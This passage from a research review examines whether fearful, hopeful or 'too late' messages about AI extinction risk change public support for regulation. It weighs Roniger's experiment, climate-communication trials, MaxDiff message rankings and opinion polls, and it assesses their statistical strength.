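About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's data concerned health. The effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, the category closest to AI. The 0.06 estimate is based on just 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found a larger effect of 0.24 for that category. People may respond less to dangers they cannot avert on their own. If so, estimates from health campaigns are too high for extinction messages.

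Extinction messages also remind people of death, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to make them defensive. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, fear appeals that used the word "death" still persuaded people on average. But when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the effect was 0.16 for these appeals and 0.34 for those without the word.

Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count this as a difference, because the two 95% confidence intervals (0.04 to 0.27 and 0.25 to 0.44) overlap slightly. Their rule is stricter than a standard significance test, which gives a P-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two averages. But this is one of many possible comparisons, and messages that mention death probably differ from the others in other ways too. The result gives some support to the idea that mentioning death weakens a message at first, but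 not to the idea that most people dismiss the message.

### What Roniger's participants read

Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI, and the fourth was a control group. All three articles said that AI seemed to be advancing quickly and that future systems could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or the systems got out of control.

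The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and emphasised promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article started with fear and moved towards hope. Roniger wrote all three to keep them fairly comparable.

The hope article was a hope appeal in that it described a threat and stressed what people are doing about it, without reassuring readers that AI is safe. Comparing its readers with the control group shows the effect of a warning combined with good news, and comparing them with readers of the fear article shows the effect of changing the emphasis.

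After reading, participants reported which emotions they had felt. They then rated the level of risk from AI on a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high") and estimated how likely a disaster was within five and ten years. In each case they answered separately for existential risk and for other large-scale risk. Roniger took the questions about a federal regulator and a six-month pause from Rethink Priorities' 2023 polling and also asked whether participants intended to read more about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months.

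### What changed

| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What predicted a higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Fear article highest, then mixed, then hope | More fear, a more credible article |
| Support for a federal regulator | All three above the control group, with no significant differences among them | More fear, higher perceived efficacy of regulation, a more credible article |
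| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article had the strongest effect | More fear, less hope |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fear and hope articles slightly above the control group | More fear, more hope |

Among participants who read the fear article, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of that in the control group.

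If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, so the rise from 2% to 9% means about 21 more people chose the top rating. The 95% confidence interval for the seven-point difference runs from roughly 3 to 11 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. However, more than nine in ten readers of the fear article did not choose the top rating.

Participants found the fear article less credible than the other versions, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. They may have reacted defensively, as the extended parallel process model predicts, or distrusted an article that presented only one side. Roniger's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

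All three articles significantly raised support for an FDA-style regulator. Support was highest in the hope group, but the differences among the three articles could be due to chance. In the poll by Elsey and Moss, whose wording Roniger followed, a regulator already had much more support than a pause. The hope article therefore had less room to show an advantage on this question than on the pause.

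Support for a pause was highest among participants who read the fear article. Participants were more supportive the more fear they felt, and less supportive the more hope they felt. This makes sense, since someone who has just read that efforts to reduce the risk are going well has less reason to want development to stop. Older people and women were also more likely to support a pause, as they were in Elsey and Moss's poll.

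### Why "hope beats fear" is wrong

The fearful article made people worry. Support for a regulator was higher after the hopeful article, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the fearful article did more to raise support for a pause, which is a stricter measure. The common summary that fear makes people worry while hope wins more support for regulation is therefore only partly accurate.

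The summary also does not distinguish the hope article from the feeling of hope. Roniger found that participants who felt more fear were more likely to support a regulator, and that increased hope did not appear to explain the hope article's high score. A campaigner would be wrong to conclude from this experiment that messages about AI should avoid frightening people.

The experiment also did not show that the two articles were equally effective. With 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between groups extends about 0.16 standard deviations in each direction, or roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. An experiment of this size would usually miss a real advantage of 0.1 standard deviations for either article.

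Roniger's experiment would probably have detected a larger advantage for the hope article. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals with efficacy statements outperformed those without by 0.22 standard deviations. If the hope article had beaten the fear article by that much, Roniger would have had about a three in four chance of finding a significant difference.

### Perceived efficacy as a possible explanation

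The hope article did at least as well as the fear article, which is surprising because it apparently frightened people less, and fear was associated with support for regulation. Roniger's explanation is that the hope article was more credible and made regulation seem more effective. The evidence comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an emotion, belief or other factor that the message changed.

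The analysis first measures how much the article changed the belief, then how strongly the belief is associated with support for the policy among people who read the same article. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hope article raises belief in the effectiveness of regulation by 0.4 points more than the fear article, and that each extra point of belief goes with 0.5 points more support. This indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 points. Suppose also that the hope article produces 0.5 points less fear, and that each point of fear goes with 0.3 points more support. This indirect effect is −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 points. The two effects add up to 0.05 points in favor of the hope article, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect, even though both mechanisms are at work.

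The second step has the same weakness as the survey correlations between perceived risk and support for regulation, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs. People who trust the government, for example, may both expect regulation to work and want more of it. If half of the association in the example arose this way, the first indirect effect would fall to 0.10 points and the fear article would come out ahead.

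The same problem affects the results for fear. People who were already worried about AI probably felt more afraid while reading and would have supported a pause anyway. Some psychologists also doubt that emotions directly cause particular behaviour, according to *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of road safety experiments. A frightened reader might support a pause, but might also stop reading the news.

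Other evidence makes perceived efficacy a plausible explanation. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they stated that the response was effective, and Roniger proposes something similar for regulation. Roniger also observed that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but supported regulating it less. Many of them may have agreed that there was a problem but doubted that a federal agency would solve it, though they may also have objected to federal regulation on principle.

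In the German telephone survey described earlier, Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements depended largely on what people thought of the planned EU rules, and that political ideology had little direct effect. This suggests that people consider what a policy contains, but the researchers asked whether the rules were strict enough, not whether they would work.

A direct test would give two groups the same frightening article, but one group's version would include an extra paragraph with evidence that regulation has reduced similar dangers. If that group became more supportive of regulation than the other, the paragraph would be the cause. The paragraph might have this effect by convincing readers that regulation works or in some other way, such as by making the article more credible, so the researchers would have to measure both.

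### How far to trust the experiment

This study is stronger than most of the tests of single articles and talks because it used random assignment and a control group. Its main design problem is that it tested only one article for each emotion. Roniger acknowledges that the fear and hope articles differed in content and credibility as well as tone, so another writer's hopeful article might do better or worse. Testing several articles of each kind would show whether the pattern depends on the emotion or on the particular text.

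The number of outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. Participants answered at least ten questions about risk, policy and their own intentions. Four groups allow six comparisons per question, or at least 60 in total, enough to produce about three false positives if the articles had no effect. The effect on perceived existential risk is the most reliable result, because it appeared in every measure of that risk. The effects on intentions to read and talk are less reliable, because they are small and based on what people expected to do over the next six months.

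Roniger acknowledges that the dissertation tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that choosing among statistical analyses was difficult. It was Roniger's first study of this kind, completed over a single summer. Roniger recommends properly designed follow-up research, including a study that questions people before and after they read.

The results still count against the simplest version of the worry that fear makes people give up. Readers of the fear article became more supportive of a regulator and a pause, and more willing to read and talk about AI risks. People who cope with fear by avoiding a subject would want to hear less about it. Readers who felt more fear also tended to be more supportive, which fits poorly with Witte's original theory that fear leads people to reject a message, while their beliefs about threat and efficacy persuade them.

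The survey may have made the fear article seem less discouraging, because its questions offered every participant a regulator and a pause as possible responses. Someone reading the article at home would have to think of a response alone. The article also only left out remedies, whereas a message that it is too late to act tells readers that remedies will fail. Bigsby and Albarracín treat saying this as distinct from not mentioning remedies. They found that fear appeals which cast doubt on the recommended response still had a positive average effect of 0.23. But that average comes from 17 comparisons, and the doubt was often partial, such as a warning that condoms do not always prevent HIV infection.

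## Whether messages that say it is too late reduce willingness to act

Frightening messages about AI differ in what they imply about remedies. The CAIS statement calls for "mitigating" a grave danger, which implies that people can still do so. Roniger's fear article left remedies out. A too-late message says that action can no longer change the outcome.

A too-late message says that no action can prevent the outcome, as in "everyone will die whatever we do." The slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is bleak, but it is not a too-late message because it is conditional and leaves open the option of not building it.

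Experiments on AI have mostly tested warnings that describe the danger, with or without a remedy. No randomised experiment appears to have tested a message saying it is too late to act on AI, so nobody knows whether, or by how much, such a message would reduce willingness to act. A test would need only two versions of one article, one ending with a paragraph that says there is still time to act and the other with a paragraph that says it is too late. Afterwards, researchers would have to correct the false impression that it is too late.

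The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) measured, among other things, how confident people were that society could reduce bias in AI. Researchers at the institute, a US communications group, tested short messages on 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. But the messages were about bias rather than extinction, and even a harsh one, which told readers that society was "failing us all", ended by urging them to act now.

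The researchers also held interviews and focus groups, where some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. According to the FrameWorks Institute, these participants seemed reassured after reading that AI has no human awareness or consciousness, and began to describe it as a technology that people can control. They felt more in control because the danger seemed smaller. But an AI system would not need to be conscious to escape human control, so campaigners worried about extinction would need another way to raise perceived efficacy.

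### Expecting superhuman AI and still wanting regulation

Polls that ask whether people think advanced AI is inevitable offer some indirect evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In it, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it was safe.

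*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette, found that 67% of the same people expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway, while 23% thought something would prevent it. Superhuman AI here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks.

These majorities must overlap, so many people evidently want rules for a technology they think is coming regardless. Only 27% of respondents did not support slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 40% of the sample (67% minus 27%) both supported it and expected superhuman AI. By the same reasoning, at least 31% expected superhuman AI and supported a pause.

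The poll also scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do.

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it | Call possible extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 15% | 79% |
| Moderate | 66% | 24% | 65% |
| Low | 54% | 31% | 48% |

Bryson Gillette found that the high-knowledge group called more strongly for heavily regulated development than people who knew little. If expecting superhuman AI made people give up on controlling it, this group should have been the least interested in regulation. But knowledge might increase both the expectation and the demand for rules, so this comparison cannot show that the expectation itself is harmless.

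Expecting superhuman AI is also different from expecting a catastrophe. Someone who is sure that superhuman AI will arrive in ten years may want regulation for that reason. Some respondents were closer to pessimism. Around half expected advanced AI to arrive quickly with minimal safeguards, and half thought it very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers did not have proper safeguards. Percentages for the whole sample cannot show whether the people who held both beliefs still wanted regulation.

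A belief in inevitability may do more damage among legislators, who decide which measures are worth attempting. In the US Senate hearings analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses often suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that a pause was unfeasible, although he knew that experts had called for one. The paper attributes his argument to a belief that AI is inevitable, but he may also have been judging what Congress was likely to pass.

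### Imagining a crisis between the United States and China

A small experiment in 2025 tested whether a frightening scenario makes people more pessimistic about cooperation. The participants were 42 members of an online chat group who were well informed about AI. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and that China would soon put it in control of the Chinese military. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and these participants had to decide whether to authorise it.

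All the participants then estimated the chance that the United States and China would cooperate in four ways within the next 100 years.

| Form of cooperation | Average without the scenario | Average after the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Allow inspections of each other's AI laboratories | 23% | 28% |
| Pause AI development together | 13% | 19% |
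| Move most AI research into a joint project | 13% | 20% |

The scenario raised all four estimates, with a combined p-value of 0.040. But with about 21 people in each group, one person answering 100% instead of 0% would raise their group's average by almost five points. The four increases are also not independent, because a participant who is optimistic about diplomacy will tend to give high answers to every question.

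Even if the result is real, it concerns what people expect governments to do, not what they are willing to do themselves. The scenario also let readers make the decision, whereas people who read a too-late message are told that no decision will help. And 38% of the scenario's readers authorised the strike, so a story like this may encourage support for military force as well as hopes for cooperation.

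### Why effort may fall before support does

Hopelessness is more likely to reduce people's effort than to reduce their support for a policy. Telling a pollster that the government should regulate AI takes little effort, so people can do it even when they think regulation is unlikely to work.

Suppose a person takes an action only when *p* × *V* > *c*, where *p* is how much they believe the action would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *V* is the value they place on avoiding it, measured in their own time, and *c* is the time the action takes. If *p* × *V* is 20 minutes, a message that halves *p* reduces it to 10. The person would still sign a petition that takes one minute, and might give a pollster the same answer as before, but would no longer write a letter that takes 15 minutes.

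Few people calculate like this, and some act out of duty or anger whatever the odds. But the example suggests that a survey could show no harm from a too-late message even if the message had stopped people from doing anything demanding. Climate researchers have measured both kinds of outcome.

### Gloomy climate messages and real effort

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or messages, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One deliberately gloomy message told participants that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and warned of terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. The passages the researchers quote offer no remedy, but they do not say that action is futile.

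Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a post about climate on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. Each page of the task contained 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

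The gloomy message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than anything else the researchers tried. The post said that cutting out meat and dairy for two meals in three could reduce food-related emissions by 60%. Because the post offered a remedy, the increase in sharing is hard to reconcile with a general loss of hope.

On average, the gloomy message did not reduce support for climate policies, but it appeared to do so among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. The researchers had not asked about this belief beforehand, so they estimated it with a statistical model.

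The gloomy message also appeared to reduce the number of trees that people planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention hopelessness as a possible reason, but fatigue is at least as plausible. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on its passage. Two of these exercises did not convey despair. One asked participants to write a letter to a child about their own efforts to protect the planet, and the other invited them to join in and work together.

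When the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, some of the reductions remained, and five other messages now seemed to increase planting. The gloomy message was not one of the five. The adjustment only partly solves the problem, because people who read slowly or carefully may differ in how willing they are to plant trees.

Further studies of effort had mixed results. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* tested doom-and-gloom arguments about the cost of inaction against neutral information, a fairer comparison than a passage from a novel. The gloomy arguments did not make people more willing to do a real task, and they slightly reduced participation in the pooled data. But *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that making climate change feel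 closer increased people's motivation to exert effort. The same approach had reduced tree planting in the 63-country study, so the type of task may matter a great deal.

Donations are another way to measure commitment, and they avoid the problem of tired participants. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 US parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter from someone living in 2050. Both described one good and one bad climate future. The letters made the good outcome seem less likely, but they did not measurably change support for climate policy or donations to a tree-planting charity. The share of parents who gave away a 50-cent bonus was three or four percentage points higher after a letter than after the report, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 10.

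This is some evidence that people can become less optimistic without becoming less generous. But the letters also increased empathy for future generations, which may have offset any effect of the lost optimism on generosity. The analysis included only parents who opened both scenarios, leaving 659 in the report group and 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. Parents who persisted with the letters may have been more committed from the start.

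### A bad future that people can still prevent

Frightening messages work better when they make clear that the outcome is avoidable. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 exercises and messages with a control group among 7,624 US adults. Having people imagine themselves in a bad future that could result from failing to address climate change raised intentions to act the most. It increased fear, anger and perceived risk, as well as intentions to take both collective action, such as volunteering, and individual action, such as driving less.

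Imagining a good future that climate action had brought about did not significantly raise intentions. This counts against the idea that communicators should replace every threat with a hopeful vision. It doesn't prove that imagining the bad future worked better, because each was compared with the control group, not with the other.

Five of the exercises and messages in the experiment stressed the benefits of action, for example by telling people how much various changes would reduce emissions. All five convinced participants that such actions have more impact, but only one, which asked people to think of personal benefits such as better health, also raised intentions. Perceived efficacy may be necessary for action, but it was not enough here. Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, and the study in 63 countries suggests that intentions and effort can move in opposite directions.

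The 63-country study tested a message that was nearly the opposite of "it is too late". Participants read that there was still time to limit climate change, and saw examples of success, including the recovery of the ozone layer. This raised support for climate policies among people with moderate to high initial belief in climate change, but not among sceptics.

### Fear, dread and the feeling of manipulation

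The title of a British survey, *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, suggests that fear helps until it turns into despair. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, then used regression to see which emotions predicted support for climate policies. People who felt one standard deviation more fear were 0.20 standard deviations more supportive, while people who felt one standard deviation more dread were 0.24 standard deviations less supportive.

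A press release about the study, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), describes dread as an overwhelming fear that comes with a sense of inevitability. If participants understood it that way, the result would support the worry that too-late messages reduce willingness to act. But participants saw only the word "dread" on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated how "helpless" they felt, which is closer to giving up, but neither that rating nor a lack of hope predicted lower support.

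The statistics are fragile too. A Bonferroni correction for the ten emotions in the analysis raises the p-values from 0.032 to 0.32 for fear and from 0.010 to 0.10 for dread, so neither remains significant. Fear and dread are also similar emotions, so a regression that includes both can give unstable estimates for each. All ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support.

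The design has other problems. The sample came from the 63-country study, so participants had already seen one of its messages or the control passage, and Gradidge and colleagues did not adjust for which one they had seen. Participants reported their general mood rather than their feelings about climate change. The emotions did not predict how many trees people planted, the measure on which despair should have been most visible.

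Gloomy messages could also fail because readers feel manipulated. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a mixture of ordinary and extreme climate headlines. Participants who had received no warning about manipulation rated the extreme headlines 4.40 out of 7 for manipulativeness, compared with 3.31 for the ordinary ones. Each additional point of perceived manipulation in the extreme headlines was associated with a 0.13-point weaker intention to reduce emissions, on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that communicators reconsider using doom to mobilise people.

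The study's own experiment casts doubt on the idea that perceived manipulation weakened intentions. A randomly chosen half of the participants first watched a video about emotional manipulation in headlines, and they rated the extreme headlines 0.94 points more manipulative than the others did. If each point of perceived manipulation lowered intentions by 0.13 points, this group's intentions should have been about 0.12 points lower. They were 0.04 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.15. The video might also have strengthened intentions in some other way, offsetting the drop. A simpler explanation is that people who dislike climate campaigns tend both to distrust the headlines and to do less about emissions. Every participant saw extreme headlines, so the experiment could not measure the effect of seeing them.

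### An openly fatalistic message about COVID-19

The closest thing to a randomised test of a too-late message is *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, in which researchers gave 851 people an optimistic message, a fatalistic one or none, and then measured their intentions to support efforts to limit the disease. Compared with no message, the optimistic message raised these intentions by 0.21 standard deviations, while the fatalistic message had an estimated effect of 0.00.

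If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the fatalistic message runs from about −0.16 to 0.16. A large loss of support is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. A campaign that chose the fatalistic message over the optimistic one would have given up a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations.

People who were already fatalistic about COVID-19 had much weaker intentions to support these efforts, with a correlation of −0.78. The fact that one message had no effect does not show that fatalism is harmless, because reading a single text may not be enough to make someone fatalistic, whereas months of hearing that nothing will work might be. But a correlation this strong could also mean that the two sets of questions partly measured the same attitude, and people who never wanted restrictions may have found it convenient to call them useless.

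### Whether the climate results apply to AI

Experiments on AI messages might produce similar results because AI, like climate change, is a large, frightening problem that no individual can solve. Both require governments to act, and people who want to help may wonder whether their contribution matters. The two problems also differ, and not all of the differences suggest the same result.

Messages that say it is too late may affect people differently on AI than on climate change, partly because AI risk is less familiar. Average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100 in the 63-country study, and many participants had presumably heard grim warnings for years, so another gloomy text could change little. Opinions about AI are less settled, as the large shifts among newcomers at the Harvard talk suggest, so a too-late message might have more influence. Climate audiences also know of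 remedies such as solar power even when a message leaves them out. Someone who hears about AI extinction for the first time may know of none, and could take a message that mentions no remedies to mean that there aren't any. On the other hand, newcomers have not yet watched years of efforts to solve the problem fail, so a too-late message might discourage them less.

Partisanship probably makes climate results too pessimistic a guide to AI, at least in the United States. The gloomy climate message lost support among people who doubted the problem, and in America those doubts largely follow party lines. AI regulation divides the parties less. In the autumn 2025 poll by Bryson Gillette, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans. People who think the danger from AI is imaginary could still react to gloom as climate sceptics did, whichever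 party they support. If the parties come to disagree more about AI, this difference between climate and AI will shrink.

Climate change and AI extinction differ most in what individuals can do about them. A person can eat less meat or pay for a tree and know that emissions will be slightly lower. Hardly any action like this exists for AI extinction, because most useful action is political and succeeds only if many others join in. This could make people who care about AI easier to discourage. But some political action, such as signing a petition, takes less effort than sorting several pages of numbers. Climate experiments that measure willingness to do such tedious work may therefore exaggerate how much a gloomy message would reduce easy political action on AI.

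Climate damage can also be more or less severe. Someone who believes it is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C can still try to keep it below 2°C, so even a very pessimistic climate message leaves readers a reason to act. A reader who fully accepted that extinction was inevitable would have no such reason. But many readers might not accept it. Roniger's participants found the fear article less credible than the others, and the claim that humanity is certain to end is much stronger than what they read.

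## Tests that rank extinction against jobs, children and other AI concerns

Most of the experiments described so far compared an extinction message with no message, neutral text or another version of the same warning. But a campaign that can afford only one advertisement has to choose between warning about extinction and something else. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested that choice by having 1,063 Americans choose among short messages about six kinds of AI risk. Existential risk came last.

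### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which respondents see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. According to *The MaxDiff System Technical Paper* (2020) by Sawtooth Software, which sells survey software, this avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people give everything a high score while others use only part of the scale. MaxDiff also forces respondents to choose between items, unlike the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi used.

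Suppose a question offers messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and someone picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. Those two choices show how the person ranks five of the six possible pairs. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and inequality each rank above extinction. The order of children and inequality is still unknown, but later questions can help settle it.

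Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each theme. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. A person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average, above the minimum of three that Sawtooth Software recommends. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. With invented numbers, if a message appeared 3,540 times and people picked it as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times, it would score 400 / 3,540, or about 0.11. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

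Analysts often fit a statistical model instead, because a message does better when it happens to appear beside weak ones. They give each message a strength, *U*, and assume that the chance of people picking message *i* as best is exp(*U*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*U*ⱼ), where the sum is over all the messages on the screen. People would pick a message with a strength of 1, shown with three messages of strength 0, as best 2.72 / 5.72 = 48% of the time. Reversing the sign of every strength gives the chance that they pick it as worst, 11%. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit everyone's choices.

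### What the respondents chose

The question was which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

| Theme | Result in the whole sample | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with little variation among messages | The same group, and women |
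| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often among the least persuasive | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often among the least persuasive | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, where it came fourth |

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. If that age group made up about an eighth of the sample, as it does of American adults, it had roughly 130 people, few enough that chance could easily move a theme up or down a place.

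Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete, immediate harms mobilise people better than abstract ones, but the order of the themes only partly supports this. Mental health is a very personal subject, yet it scored lower than weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have ever encountered. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised the score for weapons.

Other evidence supports the high score for jobs. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears that 330 Americans named in their own words. Job loss came first with 144 mentions, and AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth of 12 themes with 49. Reduced social connection came last with 11, although it was a common concern when Seismic's five-country survey asked about it directly. Loss of control therefore did better in these open-ended answers than existential risk did in the message test, but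 it is a milder outcome than extinction.

A theme can also worry people without making them act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also left out the environment, which was the most mobilising theme in a later British trial by Social Change Lab, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

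### Were the extinction messages as good as the rest?

With 1,063 people making 15 pairs of choices each, chance differences in who took part would probably change a message's score by only a few hundredths. The choice of messages adds much more uncertainty, because each theme's average depends on three sentences and another writer might have written better or worse ones.

One message accounted for the mental health theme's entire negative score: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. Someone who saw only the theme averages might have concluded that Americans don't respond to warnings about mental health, when they mainly disliked this one message.

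Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and varied both the theme and the tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. They argue that theme mattered more than tactic. But messages of equal length can still differ in quality, and matching their length may put extinction at a disadvantage. Readers already know how someone loses a job, but many need an explanation of how software could kill everyone, which is hard to fit in one sentence. A fairer comparison would have several writers draft many messages on each theme, use one group of participants to find the best message on each, and compare the best messages in another group.

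The researchers also have an interest in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's post, cites the test approvingly but notes that it is a single report arguing for one mobilisation strategy. The respondents made their own choices, but the researchers wrote the messages and decided how to describe the results. But the researchers take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want people to dismiss it.

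### A message can come last and still work

MaxDiff scores are relative. Adding the same number to every strength in the model leaves every predicted choice unchanged, because the increase cancels out of the fraction. A set of eighteen excellent messages could therefore produce the same scores as a set of eighteen useless ones. *Sparse, Express, Bandit, Relevant Items, Tournament, Augmented, and Anchored MaxDiff* (Orme, 2019) explains that standard versions of the method cannot show whether any item is good or bad in an absolute sense.

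For the same reason, the ranking cannot support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that extinction messages fail to mobilise people. It shows that respondents thought the other messages would move them more. An extinction message could come last in a ranking and still be much better than no message. Roniger's fear article, for example, raised support for both a regulator and a pause. In Wilson's pilot, 56% of people who read a short article on superintelligence said it made them moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation, though that study had no control group.

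In 2021, two progressive groups, Data for Progress and Priorities USA, tested messages supporting a bill with both MaxDiff and randomised trials. Priorities USA's *New Study Gives Progressives an Advantage on Policy Messaging* reports a correlation of 0.9 between the two rankings. The trials needed twice as many people to test half as many messages. But even messages near the bottom were likely to increase support for the bill, so a low rank does not show that a message is ineffective.

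This is good evidence that MaxDiff can identify the more persuasive of several messages. But the correlation may be imprecise, since the trials covered fewer messages and measured support for a bill, which takes less effort than contacting a representative. MaxDiff also relies on people predicting their own reactions, and in the AI Impacts poll, respondents' ratings of how compelling an argument was did not reliably predict which arguments changed minds.

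A ranking also doesn't show how much a person cares overall. In the October 2025 study for Clearer Thinking, people who were more concerned about one of 16 problems with AI tended to be more concerned about the others, and one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone terrified by all of these problems could rank them in the same order as someone mildly bothered by them.

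One remedy is anchored MaxDiff, in which respondents also say, after each choice, whether all, some or none of the messages shown would make them act. Their answers give the scores a meaningful zero, but still rely on people predicting their own behaviour. A randomised experiment with a control group could measure whether the extinction messages had any effect.

### Do people avoid thoughts of death?

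Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings about existential risk have not mobilised the public. They acknowledge that they are applying research from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

Their first explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview. Extinction messages would therefore make people defensive.

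The message test offers little support for this idea. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, but they outperformed warnings about inequality. The researchers cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as having changed public opinion. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people can respond to a message about mass death when they find it believable.

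Experiments on the theory have also failed to replicate. In a well-known 1994 study, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. In a 2022 project called Many Labs 4, Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce this result at 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants. They found no effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also found no effect in two preregistered experiments published the same year. Defenders of the theory argued that the Many Labs team had departed from its own plan, and the dispute continues. Even so, the effect is too uncertain to explain why a message about AI came last.

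### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

The researchers also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps multiplying. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. Someone who sees it grow by 1 in the first year and expects the same increase every year will predict 11.

Many extinction scenarios involve AI systems that help build better AI systems, so progress speeds up. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people who cannot picture this kind of growth find such scenarios unrealistic. It is well established that even highly educated people have this difficulty. But it does not explain the ranking well, because the threat to jobs also depends on how quickly AI improves, and jobs ranked first.

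Disbelief in the danger only partly explains why voters give AI low priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. It is not clear that teaching them about exponential growth would change their priorities.

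No published experiment appears to have tested this explanation directly. Researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of the participants how repeated doubling works, show everyone the same extinction message, and compare the two groups' responses.

### Do people need a personal connection?

The remaining explanation is that most people cannot relate an AI takeover to their own lives. It draws on the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding about memory to political engagement.

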